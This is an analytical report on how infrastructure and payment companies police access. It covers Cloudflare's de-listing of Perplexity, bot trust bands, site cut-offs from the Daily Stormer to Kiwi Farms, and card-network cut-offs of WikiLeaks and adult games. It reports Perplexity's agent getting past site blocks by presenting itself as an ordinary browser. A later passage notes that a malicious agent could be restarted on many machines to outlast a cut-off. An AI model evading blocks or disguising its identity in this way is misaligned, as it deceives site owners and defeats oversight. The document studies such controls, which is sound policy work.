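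The test domains are much harder to explain away. Cloudflare had just created them and asked Perplexity about them, so the content must have reached Perplexity despite the blocks. A request made through a rented browser would still be made on Perplexity's behalf. Harrison, a partner at an investment firm, also notes that Perplexity first said the bot "isn't even ours" and only later acknowledged using BrowserBase. He describes a similar finding from June 2024, when a website owner who had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt found in his logs that it was still visiting, using automated browsers that did not identify themselves.

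Cloudflare is an interested party because it sells protection against bots and, a month earlier, had begun trialling a system for charging AI companies per page. It also designed and ran its Perplexity test itself. Even so, the test is simple, and together with the 2024 report it is good evidence that Perplexity got around explicit blocks, though how often is unknown.

The argument about user requests is partly right. Cloudflare tested Perplexity by asking it questions, which could not show that it was crawling in bulk, and people disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to a program that fetches one page for one person. Some users quoted by Harrison see such a program as an extension of their own browser, while publishers answer that it doesn't view adverts or sign up for newsletters. But the customers who complained had refused visits of this kind, using firewall rules as well as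 robots.txt. They had also blocked Perplexity-User, which Cloudflare's documentation gives as an example of a bot driven by user action. Whether or not robots.txt should apply, sending the same request under a browser's name breaks the rule on honest identification, and that alone justified the de-listing.

### Reasons, corrections and grades in 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare launched BotBase, a searchable directory of bots. Cloudflare's previous directory contained only bots that the company considered good. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that BotBase can also track badly behaved bots, and that an operator that abuses trust will lose its Verified status. This could make de-listing more serious, because BotBase could show the operator to site owners as a known offender instead of just omitting it, as the old directory did. That would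 bring the directory closer to a blocklist.

Since 28 August, Cloudflare has shown operators whether their application is waiting, accepted or rejected. Operators had told Cloudflare that applying felt like a "black box", and some had to email support to find out whether anyone had looked at their application. A rejection now comes with a reason and steps for fixing the problem, and an acceptance shows any change Cloudflare made to the bot's classification. The classification matters because a search bot wrongly recorded as a training bot loses access to every site that blocks training. Operators can also now edit an entry instead of filing a new one.

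The three statuses apply only to applications, so none covers a bot that Cloudflare accepts and later removes, as it did with Perplexity. Laxman says that operators will later be able to claim and manage their live entries and see how websites treat their bots. A more distant goal is a channel for operators to ask websites to let them in, and neither plan has a date.

On 16 October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep evaluating bots after approving them. Rijo's report describes a system, already running inside the company, that checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down after receiving HTTP 429, the standard reply to a visitor sending too many requests. Cloudflare will turn these observations into a trust band, a range that shows how consistently the bot respects sites' preferences and which behaviours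 the assessment is based on. It plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public data site, and later to let customers choose the band below which they treat a bot's traffic differently. It has set no date for this either.

Cloudflare cites the removal of Perplexity as a precedent, but a band would work more gradually. A band reflects repeated behaviour, so a single brief lapse shouldn't ruin an operator. An operator that can see its band falling also has a chance to fix the cause before it loses access.

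The argument over whether robots.txt applies to user requests will also return with the measurements. Cloudflare's rules require both agents and crawlers to obey the file, so an assistant that ignores it because a person asked for the page will presumably drop to a lower band. An intermediary could also drop because of what some of its users do.

The bands have a more basic limitation as a safety tool, because they measure only how considerately an agent treats websites. An agent that runs scams can obey robots.txt and slow down whenever a server signals it to, and neither measurement would count against it. Detecting the scams would require evidence of how the agent treats people, which a site's traffic may not contain.

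### Where an operator can appeal

Cloudflare's policy and its announcements about BotBase describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. A rejected applicant can correct its entry and resubmit it to Cloudflare, but the documentation describes no such process for an operator that has lost its status. Any stronger right would have to come from law or a contract.

An operator can instead ask individual site owners, who are able to make exceptions, but Uptime.com's customers show how much work one exception can involve. Perplexity also took its case to the public, which depends on having an audience. A small operator with the same complaint about misattributed traffic would probably have got no coverage, and nobody outside Cloudflare would have examined the evidence.

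In its dispute with Perplexity, Cloudflare received the complaints, investigated them, decided what the evidence showed and imposed the penalty. As far as outsiders can tell, it got the central point right. An independent reviewer with access to both companies' logs could have settled the dispute over volume, probably within days, by comparing the fingerprint with BrowserBase's records.

### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

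This charge predates the Perplexity case. In July 2025, Hogg and Hwang (2025) objected in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* to Cloudflare's plan to block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. They argued that Cloudflare's policies become internet policy for a sizeable part of the web, because Cloudflare updates its list of AI bots on its own authority and most people don't change the defaults. They also saw a conflict of interest, since Cloudflare might list a new crawler that competed with one of its partners. They wanted open standards, such as an extended robots.txt, to replace one company's list.

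They report that Cloudflare is used by about 20 per cent of all websites, which still gives it a great deal of power, and by over 80 per cent of those that use a proxy. They also report that it has 82 per cent of the market for bot protection software, but then restate this as 82 per cent of the web, which contradicts their own 20 per cent figure.

Cloudflare responds that site owners make the final decision and that the technology is open. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that any server can read Cloudflare's list of trusted bots and that other organisations can publish their own. Competitors also maintain lists. DataDome promises operators a review within three to five business days in *Submit your Bot or AI Agent for verification*, and the network provider bunny.net publishes its own catalogue, *Verified bots*.

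Rival lists give site owners a choice, but they do much less for agent operators. The site picks its network provider, so an agent that wants to reach a site behind Cloudflare can't present DataDome's approval instead. Each additional list is also one more application for the operator to make. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Némethi (2025) praises the signing standard but points out that a signature gains wide trust only through a programme that Cloudflare curates, which puts new and niche agents at a disadvantage.

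Site owners are free to decide which bots to block, and they make different choices. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1 per cent block search engines. Owners can decide for themselves whether to allow training, but few could check Cloudflare's conclusion about whether Perplexity is behind millions of requests that look like Chrome. On factual questions like this, they mostly have to choose whether to trust Cloudflare.

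Outsiders also cannot easily rule out favouritism. Cloudflare's Perplexity post cited OpenAI as an example of good practice, and in July 2026, according to PPC Land, Cloudflare gave OpenAI access to signals from its network under a pilot scheme. Cloudflare now grades companies it also does business with, though nothing suggests that the partnership has influenced its judgement of any bot.

Cloudflare's dealings with Google show that its power has limits. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI training. Under the July plan, Cloudflare would have treated such mixed crawlers according to the strictest rule that applied to them, so a site that refused training would also have blocked Google's search crawler. In August, Cloudflare offered operators of mixed crawlers a way to avoid this if they honoured refusals of training, let sites opt out of AI summaries, reported which pages they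 had made available for training, and showed publicly that refusing does not hurt a site's search results.

By 15 September Cloudflare had dropped the planned block on Googlebot, and its *Have it both ways* (2026) presented a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) noted that Microsoft's Bing did not yet support the robots.txt refusal. Rijo reports that Microsoft plans for Bing to honour it from early 2027. Google had not disguised Googlebot, so Cloudflare had no reason to treat Google as it had treated Perplexity. But Google also had bargaining power that few agent operators share, because hardly any site owner can risk disappearing from its search results.

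## Cloudflare and domain registrars dropping websites, 2017–2022

Before it had a list of AI agents, Cloudflare had to decide which websites to stop serving. It cut off the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer in August 2017, the forum 8chan in August 2019 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022, but all three came back. Each time, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the decision in a blog post and argued that a company like his should not be making it.

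### What a registrar and a protection provider control

A domain registrar registers names such as example.com for website owners. A browser uses the name to look up the numerical address of the site's server. If the registrar cancels the registration, the lookup fails and links to the site stop working, even though the pages are still on the server. The owner can normally move the name to another registrar, or register a new name and tell readers about it.

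A network protection provider such as Cloudflare receives a site's traffic first and filters out attacks. The most common is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a server until it can no longer answer real visitors. If the provider drops the site, the server still works, and the site goes down only if someone else illegally attacks it. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the first requests to drop that site came from hackers who wanted to attack it.

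In these roles, neither Cloudflare nor a registrar stores the site's content, so they can't remove individual pages. They can only withdraw service from the whole site, and this works just as well against a lawful publisher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has collected examples, including one in which the Swiss bank Julius Baer pressured the registrar of Wikileaks.org to lock the domain name after the site posted documents about financial wrongdoing. A court first backed the bank, then dissolved its own order.

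### The Daily Stormer, August 2017

The Daily Stormer helped organise the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, at which a white nationalist drove into a crowd and killed a protester, Heather Heyer. The site then published an article mocking Heyer. Amy Siskind, a women's rights advocate, publicly asked GoDaddy, the site's registrar, to drop it. More than 6,500 people shared her message, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2017), and GoDaddy replied late on Sunday 13 August, the weekend of the rally.

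GoDaddy gave the Daily Stormer 24 hours to move its domain name to another registrar. A person familiar with the decision told Reuters that the company feared the site could incite more violence. According to Fortune's *Google, GoDaddy Dump Web Domain of Neo-Nazi Site Daily Stormer* (2017), the site moved to Google's registrar through an automated process shortly before 8 a.m. in California on Monday. Google announced at 10:56 that it would cancel the registration. Domain Incite noticed that Google, unlike GoDaddy, had also locked the name, which should have prevented the site from transferring it to a third registrar.

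Cloudflare would not say on Monday whether it would drop the Daily Stormer. On Wednesday 16 August 2017, three days after GoDaddy's notice, it stopped filtering the site's traffic and answering lookups for its domain names. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, did not mention any advance notice. He wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. In an email to staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he called the people behind the site "assholes" and said he had had enough.

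Cloudflare's terms allowed it to end service at its sole discretion. But Prince's post argued that due process matters more here than freedom of speech, because nearly every country accepts that people should be able to know the rules of a system they take part in. He warned that without such rules, a few companies with giant networks would largely decide what could be online. He acknowledged that his own decision failed that standard. The Benton Institute's *Fighting Neo-Nazis and the Future of Free Expression* quotes him as saying that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and thrown someone off the internet, and that "No one should have that power."

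The site had already moved to the dark web by Tuesday, according to Kestenbaum's *Neo-Nazi Daily Stormer Migrates To Dark Web After Google Boots It*. Dark web sites need no registrar, though readers need special software to reach them. Later in August, the site's webmaster apparently tried to return to the ordinary web as PunishedStormer.com, hosted by DreamHost, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group (SPLC, 2017). Prince recalled in 2019 that the interruption was brief and the site was soon back online using a competitor of Cloudflare. But New America reported that it was still on the dark web at the end of November 2017, so the return was probably less smooth than he remembered.

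In September 2019 the site went offline again. Its protection provider, BitMitigate, had ended its free plans, and SPLC (2019) reported that the site's founder was asking for $11,000 in donations to pay for the service. He complained that the provider would no longer tolerate so many attacks at a price the site could afford. One willing provider had kept the site online for a time, but the site had to pay for protection that less hated sites could get free.

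### 8chan, August 2019

On 3 August 2019 a gunman killed at least 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. He appears to have posted a manifesto on 8chan about 20 minutes earlier. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince pointed out that nearly the same thing had happened before the attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, and that the suspect in a synagogue shooting in Poway, California, had posted there too.

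Cloudflare announced on Sunday evening that it would end service at midnight, giving 8chan a few hours' notice. The announcement came nearly two days after the shooting, according to Newman (2019) in *Cloudflare Ditches 8chan. What Happens Now?* Cloudflare said 8chan was "lawless by design" and had helped cause deaths. Prince conceded that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law.

8chan was offline from early Monday, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*. Prince had predicted that it would find another provider, as the Daily Stormer had, and wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the internet's. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a University of Cambridge study, lists 8chan among the sites that re-emerged or relocated shortly after companies disrupted them.

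### Kiwi Farms, September 2022

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms had spent about a decade harassing people, many of them transgender or disabled, and publishing their private details. Some of those people killed themselves. On 5 August 2022 a forum member sent police in London, Ontario, a false report that Clara Sorrenti, a streamer and transgender activist, had committed murders and was planning more. Armed police raided her home. Harassers then tracked and threatened her and her family, and on 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to pressure Cloudflare to drop the forum.

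Cloudflare at first refused to drop Kiwi Farms. On 31 August 2022 it published *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, a long account of its policy by Prince and Starzak that did not name the site. They distinguished hosting, where Cloudflare stores the content and will remove what breaks its rules, from security services, which it would end only for legal reasons. They argued that withdrawing protection from a vile site would be like a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of bad people. They also disowned Cloudflare's earlier decisions to drop the Daily Stormer and 8chan. After both, they wrote, without giving figures, Cloudflare saw a dramatic increase in authoritarian governments asking it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications back to it.

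In a later post, Cloudflare said it had dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan because it found their content reprehensible. Prince's posts at the time had given different reasons. In 2017 he said the Daily Stormer had insulted the company, and in 2019 he said 8chan had been repeatedly linked to mass killings. A site owner who read all three posts would not have known what rule Cloudflare was applying.

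The new policy lasted three days. On 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began, Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) announced that the company had blocked the forum. Prince wrote that targeted threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had alerted police in several countries, but the danger was growing faster than they were responding. Prince denied that the campaign had directly caused the decision and asked readers not to treat the block as a precedent. He said that infrastructure companies had no way to work quickly with legal authorities in emergencies, and that he wanted one.

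Cloudflare's withdrawal did not take the forum offline. Vu and colleagues reconstructed what followed as other companies acted too.

| Date in 2022 | Who withdrew or blocked | What happened to Kiwi Farms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Same content still online at a Russian address; activity down about 20% |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian protection provider | Russian address offline; activity fell much further |
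| 15 September | DiamWall, another protection provider, and the provider of the forum's .top address | All addresses down by 18 September, including the dark web; no activity for about a week |
| 27 September | Nobody; the operator restored the site | Online for about a month |
| 23 October | Zayo and other backbone networks, which carry traffic between smaller networks | Offline for a week |
| 30 October | Nobody; the operator restored the site again | Online, with occasional interruptions |

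Earlier, in July 2021, DreamHost stopped registering the forum's domain name after its users harassed a software developer who then died by suicide. DreamHost gave the forum 14 days to find another registrar, and the forum suffered no disruption. Notice of that length protects lawful customers from being cut off by mistake, but it also gives harmful customers time to prepare.

In May 2023, Harica, a Greek company that issues security certificates for dark-web sites, gave Kiwi Farms three days to find another issuer. Its staff received threats, and also one polite message explaining that only two companies in the world issued such certificates. Harica postponed the decision the next day to wait for police investigations. Giving notice had revealed how few alternatives Kiwi Farms had, which Harica seems not to have considered.

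### What the cut-offs did to Kiwi Farms

Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so they could compare activity before and after Cloudflare's decision. Their data cover about 10.1 million posts by 59,160 users from January 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, all the posts on the rival forum Lolcow Farm, and estimates of visits to six Kiwi Farms addresses. To check the company that supplied those estimates, they compared its figures with 19 million traffic records of their own and found that it tracked trends well (a correlation of 0.83) but undercounted visits.

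After the announcement, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits jumped, but only for a few days. Once the forum was back online, its posts, active users and traffic settled at about half their earlier levels. Discussion moved to Telegram during the outages and mostly returned afterwards. Activity on Lolcow Farm, a rival forum, did not change significantly, so there is little sign that the harassment simply moved there.

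The study reports that 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members, who had written 80 per cent of the posts. These percentages overstate the effect because they count everyone who had posted since 2013, and many casual users had probably stopped years before Cloudflare acted. The halving of daily activity is better evidence, since the forum had been growing steadily until then. The study had no comparable, undisrupted forum to use as a control, and so many companies acted within weeks that it cannot separate Cloudflare's effect from the others'.

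The cut-offs also drew in 1,488 newcomers. Their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher on an automated measure of toxicity for the first two weeks, then fell to the level of older members' posts. The researchers had no data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the forum's targets were safer.

At the end of 2022 the forum's activity was still at about half its former level. Vu and colleagues noted that it recovered quickly from further attacks and interruptions, then moved mainly to the dark web between May and July 2023. They credited its resilience partly to a skilled and persistent operator. The campaigners lost interest within weeks of getting what they had asked for.

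*Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) traces how Kiwi Farms was rebuilt, using the operator's own posts, which are boastful but technically detailed. The operator bought his own servers, put others in several countries and wrote his own filter against attacks. By his account, the backbone networks had stopped blocking him by 14 January 2023. Kiwi Farms stayed up in November 2025 when a Cloudflare outage took down many large sites. Yen thinks most sites lack the skill or determination to rebuild this way, but warns that cutting off the few that have both can train them to manage without any large provider.

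### Should infrastructure companies stay neutral?

Within days, EFF called the decisions against the Daily Stormer "dangerous" (Volz, 2017, *U.S. digital rights group slams tech firms for barring neo-Nazis*). It had no sympathy for the site, but it argued that people would soon use any method that silenced neo-Nazis to silence others, and that GoDaddy and Google had followed no process that could have caught a mistake.

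The group could point to cases where this had already happened. When activists called the Yes Men published a parody of the US Chamber of Commerce's website, the Chamber complained to the network that connected the site's host to the internet. The host refused to remove the parody, so the network disconnected the host, which also took down hundreds of unrelated websites. In 2018 Cloudflare refused service to Switter, a social network where sex workers vetted clients, because of a new US law against trafficking. EFF noted that the press covered this far less than it covered Kiwi Farms.

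In December 2022 a coalition of rights groups made this argument in a joint statement, Protect the Stack. A social network can delete one post, they wrote, but an infrastructure company usually has to cut off a whole site or account. It often has no relationship with the people who write or read there, so it can't notify them or hear an appeal. Competition doesn't help if all the providers give in to the same pressure. The groups allowed for "rare exceptions" without specifying them.

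Critics replied that doing nothing also harms people. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* described the threats and violence against Sorrenti, and Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* argued that in such a case inaction "feels like aiding and abetting". The fire department comparison is weak because saving a house from fire doesn't help its owner attack the neighbours, whereas Cloudflare's protection kept the forum online while its members used it to organise harassment. The harm from Cloudflare's neutrality fell on people who had no contract with the company and no way to opt out.

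Kiwi Farms does not fit either argument well. The harm was documented and the police were slow, so waiting for a court risked further harm. Vu and colleagues estimate that if a regulator had to get a court order for each company in turn, the time between steps would stretch from hours to months. But Cloudflare's post did not quote the threats that led it to reverse its position, so outsiders had to trust that there was an emergency. The forum also kept publishing the same content from its Russian address for two days after the block. If lives depended on taking the forum down immediately, Cloudflare's decision did not do that, and Prince himself warned that it might make the forum's users more dangerous.

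Kiwi Farms' quick return led EFF to write in late 2022 that it had been wrong to treat Cloudflare's protection as infrastructure (EFF 2022). The site had replaced that protection with free software, and its pages were only slightly slower. On this view, only services without a realistic substitute, such as undersea cables, must stay neutral, and other companies may choose their customers. EFF later counted the largest backbone networks among the powerful chokepoints, since they can affect much of the web and their operators know little about the speakers.

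This test is sensible, but its result depends on who is cut off. The operator of Kiwi Farms could build his own defences, but a small charity under attack probably could not. The test also permits a refusal mainly when the site can easily get around it, so it doesn't settle what a company should do in a real emergency if refusing would work. Kiwi Farms went completely offline only after several replaceable companies had refused it in turn. Each could say that the site was free to go elsewhere, but together their refusals left it with nowhere to go for a week.

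### From websites to agents

A website is easier to target than an agent because its readers have to be able to find it. It needs a stable name and must announce any new one, which also tells its opponents where it has gone. Much of the decline in activity at Kiwi Farms came from people who stopped visiting. A scam agent contacts its victims itself, so it loses no audience by changing its address.

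Agents are also easier to restore than forums. Vu and colleagues explain that forums like Kiwi Farms are hard to suppress because the operator holds all the content and can reload it from a backup. Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model can also keep a copy of everything it needs. They could start it on another machine, or on fifty, in much less time than the nine days Kiwi Farms took to recover from its first complete outage. The effort against Kiwi Farms halved the forum's activity, but the same effort would probably achieve less against a malicious agent.

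The comparison with AI agents holds better for honest operators. A company whose agents sign their requests keeps its public keys on a web domain, and its customers and reputation are tied to that name. If a registrar suspended the domain, websites might no longer be able to recognise any of the company's agents, whereas an operator that never signs its requests would have no such recognition to lose.

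## Payment companies cutting off WikiLeaks and adult games

Unlike the operator of Kiwi Farms, who could build his own replacement for Cloudflare, a seller that loses card payments can't replace Visa or Mastercard, because it needs a network that its customers' cards already work on. Payment companies stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, after it published secret US diplomatic cables. In July 2025, pressure from payment companies led two online game shops, Steam and itch.io, to remove or hide adult games.

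### How a network's rule reaches a seller

Suppose someone uses a Mastercard to buy a game from an online shop. The payment passes through several companies:

1. The shop, which the industry calls the merchant, sends the card details to a payment processor such as Stripe.
2. The processor passes them to an acquiring bank, or acquirer, which has the network's permission to collect card payments for merchants.
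3. The network carries the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.
4. The money comes back through the acquirer and processor to the shop, which pays the game's developer a share.

Mastercard's contracts are with banks. Mastercard (2026) requires each acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments, to sign a written agreement with every merchant or to work through a registered payment company that does so. The acquirer's agreement must include the substance of a long list of network rules. Rule 5.12.7 on that list is titled "Illegal or Brand-damaging Transactions", so a lawful sale can still break the rules if it damages the brand.

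The acquirer is responsible to Mastercard for anything its merchants do wrong. If Mastercard finds a breach, it can fine the acquirer, which must promptly make the merchant stop. The acquirer, but not the merchant, can ask a senior Mastercard official to review the fine. A platform that sells other people's products must check that all its sales are legal, follow the network's rules and take place "in an ethical manner".

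A developer may be four contracts away from the company that wrote the rule. Each company in between risks a fine if it keeps a doubtful merchant, but loses only that merchant's fees by dropping it. So vague rules are likely to become stricter as companies pass them down the chain.

### WikiLeaks, December 2010

PayPal seems to have acted first, in early December. On Monday 6 December the banking arm of the Swiss Post Office closed an account belonging to WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, saying he had given false information. By the next day Mastercard was cutting WikiLeaks off. Emirates 24/7 reported that Mastercard cited a rule against "directly or indirectly engaging in or facilitating any action that is illegal", although no court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law. Donors could still use Visa until it stopped payments later that month. Bank of America and Western Union also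 refused to handle donations.

US officials had publicly condemned the release of the cables and said it endangered lives. WikiLeaks blamed the cut-off on letters from the State Department and on individual politicians, including Senator Joe Lieberman, according to TechNewsWorld's *Wikileaks Muzzled by Donations Blockade*. In The New American's *Documents Show Lieberman, King Behind Financial Blockade of WikiLeaks*, Lieberman's spokesperson said that neither the senator nor his staff had contacted Visa or Mastercard. The companies may have been responding to the public criticism alone.

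In October 2011 Assange said that the blockade had cost WikiLeaks 95 per cent of its revenue and might force it to close by the new year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business* reported that WikiLeaks needed $3.5 million to operate for another year. Other reports described the 95 per cent as a share of what WikiLeaks could have received, which is harder to check. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, said it had been handling about 70,000 euros a day just before the cut-off, according to a Reuters report carried by VINnews. At that rate WikiLeaks would have raised a year's budget in under six weeks. But the cables had just made WikiLeaks world news, and donations would probably have fallen as interest faded. The loss was clearly severe, but any percentage relies on a guess about how long the surge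 would have lasted.

DataCell challenged the cut-off in court over a contract it signed in June 2011 with Valitor, which processed Visa and Mastercard payments in Iceland. Valitor had tested and opened the payment connection, then promptly closed it. An Icelandic court ruled in July 2012 that this broke contract law, Finextra reported. On 24 April 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the decision and gave Valitor 15 days to reopen the connection or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day. American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling* confirmed that Valitor then began processing payments.

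By then, WikiLeaks had gone more than two years without this source of income. DataCell won because Valitor had broken their contract, although WikiLeaks supporters called the ruling a victory for freedom of information. Without a contract, DataCell would have needed another legal argument. It had also complained to the European Commission that Visa and Mastercard were breaching competition law, but payments resumed because of the contract claim against Valitor, a local company.

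### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

The campaign against adult games began with *No Mercy*, which was briefly available on itch.io before the site banned it in April 2025. On 11 July, the campaign group Collective Shout published a letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies. According to 404 Media, the group asked them to stop processing payments for gaming platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

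Four days later Steam, Valve's PC game shop, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed restrictions from payment companies. On 23 July itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the site apologised for the sudden disruption and said its payment processors had been scrutinising its content.

The companies gave different accounts of who had required the changes.

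| Company | Its position | Its account |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard | Runs the card network | It had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it allowed all lawful purchases |
| Stripe | Processes payments for itch.io | Its banking partners did not allow sexually explicit content, although card networks generally did |
| Valve | Runs Steam | Payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games, citing Rule 5.12.7 and risk to Mastercard's brand |
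| itch.io | Runs its own shop | It had to act quickly because its processors were examining its content |

Mastercard issued its denial on 1 August in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025). The denial and Valve's reply, published by GamingOnLinux (2025), could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Mastercard's rule could have made processors afraid to handle games that Mastercard itself never looked at. Mastercard's statement that it allows all lawful purchases is harder to reconcile with a rule against brand damage, since Valve had told the processors that it tried to sell only legal games.

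Mastercard permits adult content under conditions. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires sites with user-uploaded adult material to verify uploaders' identities, review everything before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. If a person shown in a video says they didn't consent to it and the site disagrees, a neutral body must decide at the site's expense. Mastercard can therefore use the same chain of contracts to enforce prohibitions and to require independent review.

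On 31 July itch.io made free adult games visible again because they need no payment processor, but paid ones stayed hidden. The site's owner, Leaf Corcoran, said he would bring the paid games back slowly while talks with processors continued, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Itch.io is relisting free NSFW content today*. Itch.io also began looking for other processors to handle payments that Stripe would not. Steam kept its new restrictions.

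The campaign had named particular themes, but itch.io hid its entire adult catalogue. The International Game Developers Association said it was "seriously alarmed". Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content* reports that the vague new rules on both sites also unfairly affected developers. A shop under time pressure can hide a whole category much faster than it can review each game. A network provider told to stop a dangerous type of AI agent would likewise be tempted to block a whole category instead of reviewing each agent.

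### Why payment companies want to be able to refuse

When a merchant fails, customers who never received what they paid for can reclaim the money through their card companies, and the acquirer may have to cover the refunds. Mastercard therefore requires acquirers to get its written consent before taking on new airlines, tour operators and other businesses that collect large sums long before delivering anything.

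Payment companies also have legal reasons to refuse customers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that US regulators and law enforcement expect financial institutions to act as "gatekeepers" and keep criminals out of the financial system. The firm argues that these institutions therefore need discretion over whom they serve. They can't refuse a customer because of race or religion, but they aren't public utilities or government bodies bound by the constitutional protection of speech. *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely* (Thiruchelvam, 2026) describes turning a customer away as a basic risk management tool.

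This argument works best for fraud and unpaid refunds, where a company can estimate its losses and ask a merchant for a deposit instead of refusing its business. Damage to reputation is harder to estimate. A bank can lose customers over a merchant that has done nothing illegal, but campaigners can create that risk deliberately. If companies drop the merchant in response, they give other campaigners a reason to try the same thing.

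### When officials apply the pressure

Collective Shout is a private group and was free to ask companies to stop serving a shop. US law treats threats from officials differently, as two court cases show.

Backpage was a classified advertising site with sections for jobs, rentals and "adult" services. After it won several lawsuits over laws against sex ads, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard in 2015 demanding that they stop processing payments for ads on the site. Both companies stopped processing payments for the whole site, including its ordinary ads. Backpage made its ads free to keep its customers, but it could not survive for long that way, according to Courthouse News.

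A federal appeals court ruled against Dart on 30 November 2015, in an opinion written by Posner (2015), *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*. Officials may express an opinion about a business, but Dart had signed the letter as sheriff and written it to compel the companies to act. The threatened prosecutions would have come from other agencies, not from Dart (MediaPost, *Sheriff Can't 'Throttle' Backpage By Threatening Credit Card Companies*), but the court still found the threat unlawful. It ordered an injunction against Dart, but this did not require Visa or Mastercard to resume serving Backpage.

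The second case involved a regulator with direct authority over the companies. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, of threatening companies she supervised so that they would cut ties with the NRA. In May 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the conduct the NRA alleged would violate its free speech rights. FIRE, a free speech group that supported the NRA, quotes the court's principle that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". According to ABA Journal, the court also said that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official who has more direct power over them.

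The ruling didn't establish that Vullo had made the threats, because at that stage the court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. Her lawyer told The Washington Times (2024) that the allegations had no evidentiary merit. The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which ended it in July 2025 with *NRA v. Vullo* (2025). The judges accepted that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation, but held that the law had not been clear enough when Vullo acted for her to be personally liable. The rule that the NRA helped establish may still protect others.

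These cases would have helped WikiLeaks only if it could show that an official had threatened the payment companies. Public condemnation would not have been enough. They would help a game developer only if an official had been behind the campaign. An operator whose AI agent loses access would face the same difficulty, and might never learn whether an official had contacted the intermediary.

### The fair banking order of August 2025

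On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans, against what its supporters call debanking, which means refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful business. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) summarises the order as a ban on such refusals by financial institutions of any size. So far, federal agencies have carried it out mainly by changing their own rules, investigating banks and sending warnings.

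In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, finalised a rule that removes reputation risk from bank supervision. The rule also bars the agencies from pushing banks to close accounts over customers' views, protected speech or lawful but politically disfavoured business (OCC, 2026). It took effect on 9 June. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February.

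The rule limits pressure from regulators, but a bank can still drop a controversial customer on its own initiative. It also left the card networks' rules in place, and the edition of Mastercard's rulebook dated 2 June 2026 still includes Rule 5.12.7.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further by pressing the payment companies themselves. On 26 March 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard against denying people services over their political or religious views. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reports that he also told the card networks to find and stop such refusals by their member banks. This would use the networks' power over banks to protect customers' access to services, but would also give the networks another reason to supervise whom banks serve.

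In October 2026 the OCC reported that some of the largest US banks had let political concerns affect whom they served, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political 'Debanking'* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act against discriminatory debanking, though Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether it has the authority. The administration has its own stake in the issue. Among the examples in its letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) includes a footnote citing a news report that JPMorgan had admitted closing Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A company that wants to avoid trouble now has to consider which refusals the current government objects to, and a later government may object to different ones.

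### MATCH, a shared list of expelled merchants

When an acquirer drops a merchant, it may have to warn all other acquirers through a Mastercard database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants). This database is a close precedent for a shared list of expelled AI agents.

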